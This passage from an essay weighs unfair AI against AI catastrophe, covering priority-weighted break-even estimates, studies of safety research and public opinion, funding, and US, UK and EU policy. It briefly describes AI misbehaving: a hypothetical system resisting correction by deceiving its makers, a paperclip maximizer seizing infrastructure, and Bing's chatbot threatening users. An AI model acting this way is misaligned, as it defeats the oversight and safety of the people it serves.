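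Some philosophers think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit called this the Priority View. It implies that an extra year of life for a homeless woman counts for more than an extra year for a well-off woman, even if both would enjoy it equally. On this view, equality has no value in itself, so there is no reason to make rich people poorer if nobody else gains.

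In the worked example, unfair AI cost 5 million life-years over a decade, and a catastrophe would cost 32 billion. If the losses of unfair AI's victims count *w* times as much as other people's, the break-even probability becomes

*p* = *w* × 5 million / 32 billion.

| Weight on the losses of unfair AI's victims | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% (1 in 6,400) |
| 3 | 0.047% (1 in 2,100) |
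| 10 | 0.16% (1 in 640) |
| 51 | 0.8% (1 in 125) |
| 64 | 1% (1 in 100) |

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, counting harm to the victims of unfair AI three times over still leaves the catastrophe's expected harm about 21 times as large. The weight would have to exceed 64 to reverse the ranking, or 51 at the expert panel's rate of about 0.8 percent a decade. The skeptical group in the 2024 study gave a figure already close to the break-even level for 800 million deaths, so at that figure even a slight priority for the victims of unfair AI would reverse the ranking.

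One way to judge the size of a weight of 64 is to use a common rule in economics, which treats a dollar as worth twice as much to someone with half the income. If life-years followed the same rule, a weight of three would apply to people with a third of the average income. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a weight of 64 would apply to someone living on $875 a year, or $2.40 a day. Almost none of the people Robodebt billed were that poor.

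Some people might give the worst off absolute priority, so that any loss to them outweighs any gain to people who are better off. That seems to put fairness ahead of preventing a catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is. It also means that saving a destitute man from losing a day's pay comes before saving the lives of a million people who are slightly less poor.

A more basic problem with both versions is that they give extra weight only to the victims of unfair AI. Catastrophes kill poor people too, and probably first. Jecker and colleagues mention a standard formula from safety engineering, in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. A new pathogen might be equally deadly everywhere, but people who can't afford to stay home from work are more exposed to it, and people without savings or a nearby hospital are more vulnerable. If a cyberattack led to food shortages,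 rich people could outbid everyone else for what was left.

Let *s* be the share of the catastrophe's victims who are as badly off as the victims of unfair AI. Giving them the same weight changes the break-even probability to

*p* = *w* × 5 million / (32 billion × (1 − *s* + *s* × *w*)).

If half of the dead are as badly off as the people whom unfair AI harms, giving harm to the badly off three times the weight raises the break-even probability only to 0.023 percent, and no weight can raise it above 0.031 percent. If all of the dead are that badly off, the weights cancel out and the break-even probability stays at 0.016 percent. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, even absolute priority for the badly off can't reverse the ranking unless fewer than 1 in 64 of the dead are that badly off. The true share is likely to be far higher, since most of the world's people are poorer than an Australian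 on unemployment benefits.

Giving priority to the worse off affects choices within each cause more than the choice between them. It gives a regulator with few auditors a reason to check welfare systems before music recommendations, and a pandemic program a reason to buy masks for clinics in poor countries first.

### Who chooses the values

Anyone who ranks dangers must decide what counts as a loss. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that a small and unusual group of people was making such decisions for everyone. They were criticizing their own field, since both worked at university institutes that study threats to humanity. They borrowed the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce.

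Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines longtermism and total utilitarianism with transhumanism, the hope that technology will turn people into something better. The original definition of an existential catastrophe includes any failure to reach the highest level of technology. A billion years in which people lived sustainably and equally, but without much technical progress, would therefore count as one. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, and another in which 90 percent of a transhumanist association's members were men.

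Cremer and Kemp also argue that such values affect policy without anyone noticing. Toby Ord considered AI the greatest danger of the next 100 years, but recommended research into safe superintelligence instead of stopping or delaying the technology. Someone who shared his estimate but didn't want superintelligence might prefer a ban. Cremer and Kemp point out that researchers in the field were more willing to consider bans on dangerous biology than on AI, and suggest that these researchers may have treated AI more gently because it is central to the future they want.

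This criticism is convincing against rankings that depend on trillions of future lives. It is much weaker against the fear that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people, because people can have that fear without holding an unusual philosophy. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that an unrepresentative view can still be correct, and that most people would probably agree that extinction is bad.

Their remedy, panels of ordinary citizens who debate which risks are worth taking, might even move catastrophe up the list. They favor these panels partly because diverse groups make fewer mistakes in models of group problem-solving. But they also report that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that climate assemblies have called for sweeping action. A citizens' panel on AI might demand both fair welfare systems and a halt to superintelligence.

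Lazar and Nelson raised a similar concern in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, when the British government had just put £100 million into a task force on advanced AI. They argued that the technical research then setting the agenda for AI safety was too narrow. They wanted researchers to study AI together with the people and institutions that use it, and thought only this approach could limit both present and future dangers. Their complaint is about who defines safety, and it doesn't require putting fairness above preventing catastrophe.

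AI ethics has had a similar problem. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none came from Africa or South America.

### What safety researchers write about

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) measured how much published AI safety research deals with racism. The study covered 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven conferences are mainly technical, and three are about ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or other. A second version of the model then rechecked the 8,374 safety and ethics papers and removed those in which the topic was only a side issue. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

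The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), when they slightly outnumbered ethics papers. The two groups of papers differed greatly in what they studied and how.

| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
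| Studies people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race. Across both groups, 254 papers focused on race, and three of them described racial harm as a safety problem. To check the labels, Silva had a model from another developer classify samples of the papers. A co-author of the study then judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 96.

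Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts don't establish this, because Silva didn't measure severity and some of the contrast comes from the study's definitions. Silva acknowledges that research on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing a plague could have been counted as mentioning no harm at all.

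Many of the safety papers are about the inner workings of models, so their abstracts may have had no reason to name a particular community. Most of the safety papers also weren't about catastrophe, since only 28 were mainly about AI deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

Ninety-one of the safety papers tested models for harmful or untrustworthy output, which includes bias, but none made race a substantial topic. Several other papers found that methods meant to make models safer, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English. Their abstracts presented this as a question of ethics, but a method that treats Black users' ordinary speech as abuse also fails as a safety method.

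Silva's best evidence about power comes from the companies' own rules. The leading AI developers have published policies that list which dangerous model abilities require extra safeguards. The policies focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA's is an exception because it requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's also covers discriminatory results. These policies affect when a company has to act, and the companies wrote them without asking the public.

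### The people who would die have no say either

Victims of Robodebt eventually gave evidence to a Royal Commission and won two settlements. People who would die in a pandemic in 2035 can't do anything similar, because they don't know they would be its victims, and some of them are children or haven't been born. In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) call for a bioethics that covers several generations.

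Jecker and colleagues reply that if AI ends humanity, the people who would have been born later are not wronged by never existing. That is a reasonable objection to counting trillions of possible lives, but it doesn't apply to a child born in 2030 who dies of an engineered disease five years later.

However, advocates have a lot of freedom when they speak for people who can't answer. A woman wrongly accused by a welfare system can contradict an activist who claims to represent her, but if a catastrophe kills people in 2035, nobody can ask them whether they would have accepted constant surveillance to lower the risk. That is a good reason to put proposals made on their behalf to a citizens' panel, whose members would have to live with the measures and might also die in the catastrophe.

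### What a ranking tells the victims

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short companion to their article, Jecker and colleagues complain that talk of annihilation makes present harms look "trifling." Silva quotes an example from a 2023 interview. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." Cancer and murder would also cease to matter after extinction, but people don't treat that as a reason to neglect them in the meantime.

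Putting one problem first doesn't have to insult anyone. A nurse who treats a heart attack before a broken wrist isn't saying that the patient with the broken wrist matters less. But that patient might conclude that she does if the hospital never got around to treating broken wrists, and if nearly everyone who had one came from the same poor neighborhood.

Deborah Hellman argues that power affects whether an act demeans someone, which helps explain why ranking harms insults victims in some cases and not in others. An executive who sells face-recognition software may well demean a wrongly arrested Black woman by telling her that her case is minor beside extinction. A health official who explains why vaccines got this year's money probably doesn't demean anyone. The insult depends on who is speaking and on whether the victims ever get help. The risk of insulting victims is a reason to choose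 words carefully and to keep working on fairness, but it doesn't affect which harm is larger.

### Whose interests it serves

Gebru also thinks the warnings help the companies that make them. She told Democracy Now! that executives such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent." She said they lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules that should restrain it. Lennard complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich.

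Jecker and colleagues argue that companies leading the public debate on AI ethics have a conflict of interest because they profit from AI. Cremer and Kemp (2024) write in a republished version of *Democratising Risk* that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who are adding to the danger.

In a 2024 paper that Silva summarizes, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace much of the AI safety movement to a set of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace those ideologies to the eugenics movement and its ideas about intelligence. They argue that people who hold these beliefs expect superintelligence to bring either paradise or destruction, and so want to build it first instead of giving it up.

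None of this shows that the danger is imaginary. Fire is a real danger even though insurance companies profit from the fear of it, and someone who has never heard of transhumanism can worry about an engineered virus. Researchers have given warnings as well as executives. Chivers reports that leading AI pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google before giving his own.

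The charge is more persuasive when applied to what some companies ask for. If a product might kill everyone, that is an argument for outside inspection and strict liability rather than self-regulation. So when an executive gives such a warning, officials can learn something by asking what the executive wants them to do. The history of eugenics is also a reason to distrust any claim that more intelligent beings matter more. Dan Hendrycks argued against a similar idea when he warned against letting happier machines replace humanity.

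### What an emergency might excuse

Jecker and colleagues fear that longtermism could justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today to prevent a predicted extinction. Cremer and Kemp give historical reasons for the same concern. Forty-five days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed officials to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that such powers save lives.

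Nick Bostrom considered what governments would have to do to prevent a catastrophe if a new technology made it easy for almost anyone to destroy civilization. His suggestions included requiring every citizen to wear a device with cameras and microphones. AI would help monitor the recordings, and officials could send drones or police to stop a suspect before anything happened. Such a system would also produce false accusations, probably on a larger scale than Robodebt.

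Someone can put catastrophe first without accepting any of this if they believe that people may work on the most important problem only in ways that respect others' rights. Many activists hold this view. After an attack by a man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group, the organization, which campaigns against the AI race, said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence." Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the statement and also explains how utilitarian logic can seem to permit killing one person to save many.

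Even people who care only about expected harm have a reason to be wary of emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp point out that measures against a risk create risks of their own. Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 0.1 percentage points, saving 32 million life-years in expectation, but would also create a 1 percent chance of a lasting dictatorship over all eight billion people. The surveillance would do more harm than good if living under that dictatorship were as bad for each person as losing five months of life.

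## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention and money from fairness?

Joy Buolamwini objects to ranking catastrophe first because she thinks it draws money and legislators' attention away from people whom AI already harms. Other critics make the same complaint about any prominent talk of extinction. Whether they are right about this effect doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. The effect may also differ for public attention, money and law.

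### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this complaint from news articles and blogs and turned them into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while asking to regulate themselves.
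   - AI companies turn the discussion toward future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist one day.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does now.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of step 1. They think ChatGPT explains the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, better than fear does. ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rapid progress that followed made more people worry. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long had great influence over policy, and they usually played risks down. A company that tells the public its product could kill everyone also invites more regulation. As for politicians, California's governor,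 Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

They also reject step 2, because worry about one danger of AI can lead people to take its other dangers more seriously. They accept that some distraction is possible but find the argument "largely unsupported." One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

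These are good objections to the argument as Swoboda and colleagues wrote it, but Buolamwini's complaint doesn't depend on all four effects. A foundation with a fixed budget could read about extinction and move a grant away from fairness work. Most of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence is also from 2023 and 2024, before the US government turned against work on bias.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) points out that two neighboring fields may share a fixed amount of attention and money, in which case one can gain only if the other loses, or that interest in one field may increase the total available to both.

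Suppose donors give $50 million a year to work on fairness and $50 million to work on catastrophe, then raise the amount for catastrophe by $20 million. If the total is fixed, funding for fairness falls to $30 million. If new interest in AI raises the total to $130 million, catastrophe can get $70 million and fairness $60 million. Fairness then has more money but a smaller share, 46 percent instead of 50, so people on both sides could cite the same budget as evidence. Even then, concern about catastrophe could have diverted money from fairness, which might have received $65 million if nobody had talked about extinction.

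### What headlines do to readers

The most careful test of the effect on public opinion is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and preregistered them by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

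Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

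Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines affected these ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
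| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
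| Same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted their *p*-values upward, because with that many tests some would probably look significant by luck.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, at least on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms, which rose slightly in most of the comparisons. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

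The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. After reading about extinction, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, it fits the critics' concern that present harms can seem minor beside the end of humanity. But it did not appear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Study 3 is the better evidence, although it can't rule out a small effect.

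Hoes and Gilardi mention misinformation and job losses as well as bias among the "immediate harms" in these experiments, so participants could have become less concerned about bias and more concerned about jobs without changing the average much.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to Häggström's summary, Friedrich found in 2023 that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

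### Years of news

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi measured people's reactions to five headlines, so their results don't show how reading such stories every week for years affects people. By then, even the group that read no headlines had lived through a year of prominent warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already lowered concern about bias, they would have done so in all four groups, and the experiment could not have detected the effect.

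The experiment also gave some participants stories about extinction without taking away any stories about bias, whereas in a newspaper one story can displace another. The ratings have a similar limitation, because a person can rate two problems nine out of ten, but a legislator with only one afternoon for hearings has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, therefore counts the result as evidence that concern about catastrophe does not distract individuals. It leaves open whether such concern changes institutions' agendas, funding, expertise or regulation.

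The available counts of news stories don't suggest that coverage of extinction has displaced coverage of bias. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analyzed 16,312 English-language articles about harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0 percent of them, existential risk in 7.24 percent, and economic harms such as job losses in about 25 percent.

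These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the harms, and when they checked a sample of 1,060, about 15 percent were in a clearly wrong category. Counting articles also gives a front-page warning from Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. Still, the error would have to be large for figures of 13 percent and 7 percent to be consistent with coverage of extinction crowding out coverage of bias.

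Both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues rely on work by Grunewald, who looked at several indicators of interest in AI ethics after the 2023 warnings, including policy, Google searches and grants to organizations in the field. Interest and funding mostly held steady or grew during the rest of that year. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. A sudden collapse of interest in fairness is therefore very unlikely. But GPT-4 had come out that March, and rising interest in almost everything about AI could have hidden any damage the warnings did.

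Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics, though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of taking all the attention. The safety researchers he talks to seldom complain about work on ethics, and are mostly annoyed by claims that their own work is harmful and should stop. He says his sympathies are mainly with AI safety. His observation is useful evidence about who is complaining, but it doesn't show that the complaint is wrong, because people whose cause is getting more attention have little reason to ask others to be quiet.

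People outside AI ethics now make similar complaints. In his November 2026 interview with Mills, Ethan Mollick accepted that people should worry about an apocalypse but feared that they would soon be unable to talk about anything else. He wanted them to discuss jobs, schools and health care. He did not mention bias, so less talk of extinction might lead to more talk of automation rather than fairness.

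An experiment by campaigners suggests the same. In October 2025 Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which was most and which was least compelling (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst, and those about inequality also did poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, but they advise other campaigners to talk about everyday harms because warnings of extinction move so few people. If they are right, such warnings are unlikely to be the main reason the public neglects unfair AI.

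### Where the money comes from

Work on AI catastrophe gets far more private money than it did a few years ago. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The table compares these figures with those for Humanity AI, the largest recent commitment by foundations that work on AI's effects on society.

| Funder | Purpose | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
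|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | AI safety | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | $60 million | $200 million |
| Ten smaller funders | AI safety | About $97 million | About $402 million |
| Humanity AI | AI and society | Announced in October | $100 million (yearly average of a five-year pledge) |

The safety funders' totals are about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both are rough because some money appears twice when one funder gives through another, and some of the 2026 money may never arrive. In June, the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalizing safety grants, but it had not published a list of them by November 1.

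Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly half of the expected growth. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, a narrower category than Manifund's. The organization expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The older estimate of under $100 million a year for the whole world is badly out of date, which weakens the case that catastrophe deserves priority because people neglect it.

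On the fairness side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, announced Humanity AI in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. Only part of the money is for fairness, since it will also support the arts, education, labor, democracy and security, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). The spending has started slowly. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) describes a first round of $8 million for nine organizations, with another $10 million to follow through an open call.

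The gap between $1.85 billion and $100 million doesn't show that safety has drawn money from fairness. The table leaves out public bodies and companies, which do much of the work on fairness. To show diversion, a critic would need to find donors who cut their fairness grants to pay for safety, or who would have funded fairness if they had never heard of the risk of extinction from AI.

The biggest donor to AI safety is unlikely to have diverted money from fairness work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and its other causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If its AI grants had displaced other spending, that spending would more likely have been on malaria nets than on audits of hiring software. But Coefficient says it is also significantly increasing its giving to health and animals this year.

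Smaller donors may have to choose more directly between preventing catastrophe and promoting fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends mostly on reducing existential risk, divided its main 2026 round into three tracks, one of them called "Fairness." That track received $8.02 million of about $63 million. The name doesn't show how much of that money funded work on biased systems. But it suggests that a donor can support both aims from one budget, and that the two can then compete for it.

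Staff are harder to count than money. The funders on Manifund's list employ the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient. These staff choose and manage grants, so the figure doesn't include the researchers the grants pay for. Counts of research papers give a rough idea of which topics researchers are choosing. In Silva's count of conference papers, safety papers had overtaken ethics papers by 2025, which could mean that researchers changed fields or that new ones joined.

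### Cuts to research on bias

The clearest recent cut to fairness funding came from the US government. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, began canceling grants it had already awarded. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the total at around 430 grants worth $328 million. Eos (2025) cites a government post that gave a total of 402 grants worth $233 million.

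Only some of this money was for AI, and even less was for fairness. The canceled projects included work on deepfakes and misinformation, and many programs to bring underrepresented groups into science. One computer scientist lost a grant to study how AI could reduce bias in medical information, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*.

Politics led to these cuts to NSF grants in 2025, and fear of an AI catastrophe had no visible part in them. Eos connects the cuts to an order that President Donald Trump signed on January 21, 2025, and the Indianapolis Business Journal describes them as part of his campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. That campaign also ended research on heat waves and online misinformation, and nobody cut that research to make room for AI safety. Money for work on catastrophic risk came mainly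 from private donors.

Companies came under similar pressure. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee sent subpoenas to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025) reports that the committee was investigating past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to prevent "harmful and biased outputs." The investigation worried experts including Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist whose scale of skin tones helps developers make products that work for darker-skinned people. A company that expects a subpoena for reducing bias has a strong reason to do less of it, regardless of its managers' views on the risk of extinction.

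### American policy since 2025

Concern about AI catastrophe lost influence in Washington at the same time as concern about fairness. On his first day back in office, Trump canceled a rule that required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government how those models worked before releasing them. Fortune (2025) describes the rule as one of the main parts of Biden's order still in effect. It was also the part most relevant to catastrophe.

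A few weeks later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) changed its instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, reports that NIST removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the scientists and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead.

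Officials removed both fairness and "AI safety" in one revision and added economic competitiveness as a goal. This is strong evidence that concern about catastrophe didn't lead them to drop fairness, because officials preoccupied with catastrophe would have kept "AI safety."

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan. According to Tech Policy Press, the plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and DEI from its guide to managing AI risks. The administration released the plan with an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Just before the announcement, Fortune reported that David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, had been criticizing "woke AI" for more than a year.

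Bias thus stayed on the government's agenda, but the administration used the word mainly for chatbots with liberal opinions, while researchers such as Buolamwini use it for systems that work less well for some groups or treat them worse. A political dispute over the word displaced the researchers' concern, and that dispute would probably have happened even if nobody had ever predicted a machine takeover.

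### The British institute

Britain is the critics' strongest example. On February 14, 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech." It would instead study "the most serious risks," some of which could lead to a catastrophe. These include the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

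Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" about a government agency dropping its focus on bias in AI (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

The government denied that anyone would lose out. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and work to check that organizations use AI responsibly.

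If Hogarth is right, the new name mostly described a choice the institute had already made. Concern about catastrophe probably shaped that earlier choice, because the institute grew out of the £100 million task force whose narrow technical focus Lazar and Nelson criticized in 2023, when worry about extreme risks was at its height. As a result, bias probably got less attention from one well-funded public body.

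Work on bias might not have received the £100 million otherwise. Ministers created the task force because they were worried about the most advanced systems, and without that worry they might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. Concern about catastrophe also can't fully explain the new name. Kyle announced it just after an international summit in Paris and presented it as part of a plan for economic growth. Several of the risks on the new list, such as fraud and child abuse images, are present harms unrelated to extinction.

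In his letter, Kyle also kept loss of control on the agenda, warning that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. It describes its mission as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI, so a British applicant rejected by a biased system has to look for help elsewhere.

### Laws with different thresholds

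Some newer laws cover only disasters, though their thresholds are far below hundreds of millions of deaths. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to plan for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. New York's RAISE Act, in the version legislators passed in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, and neither law would cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants.

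A law on catastrophic risk that omits fairness doesn't necessarily draw attention or money away from it. California adopted SB 53 and its rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems within months of each other. The hiring rules took effect on October 1, 2025, two days after Newsom signed SB 53. Legislators can still run out of time or political will for a second AI bill, so competition between the two concerns is a real risk.

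The European Union's AI Act addresses both concerns. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing, to check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. It separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce very large-scale risks.

The duties for powerful models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027. On dates alone, this looks like the pattern critics predict, in which protection against unfair treatment is delayed while protection against catastrophe goes ahead. The Commission gave different reasons for the delay. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to reduce the cost of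 regulation for business.

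## Do the two harms share causes and remedies?

If unfair AI and an AI catastrophe had the same causes, one set of remedies might prevent both, and nobody would have to choose which to put first. Brauner and Chan take roughly this view, calling the choice between present harms and future dangers a "false dichotomy."

### Common causes

Brauner and Chan name two main causes. One is that engineers don't know how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Their example is the American health score, which predicted cost instead of need. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could kill people on a huge scale. The other cause is that organizations have strong incentives to use AI before anyone has checked it properly, and often face few consequences when it does harm. For example, Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users.

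Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, add the example of language models, which produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained similar material. Developers can filter out both.

The first cause, a wrong goal, covers fewer cases than it seems to. Robodebt's formula did what officials designed it to do, and a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is doing what its user wants. Even where this cause applies, the remedy may differ. The health score's manufacturer could change what the software predicted, but a system that could deceive its makers might resist such a correction. Weak accountability is a more widely shared cause. It helps explain why the Australian government kept Robodebt going for years after public criticism began, and it could let a company release a dangerous model to stay ahead of its rivals.

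### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a more direct connection, in which everyday harms from AI help cause an existential catastrophe.

A decisive risk is the risk that one abrupt, overwhelming event causes such a catastrophe. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes over computers, factories and power grids because they help it make more paperclips, and each gain makes it harder to stop.

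An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms that each weaken institutions a little, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines this happening in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and AI systems single out some people for unfair scrutiny. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

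One objection is that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing how Covid-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread than that its damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh considers this a reason to monitor them, and hopes that computer simulations will test the idea. For now, the story of 2040 describes a possible path without estimating its probability.

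Discrimination is also a small part of the account. Cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation cause most of the damage, so someone could accept the whole account and still think that fixing biased hiring tools would do little to prevent the collapse.

### From unfair decisions to a failed crisis response

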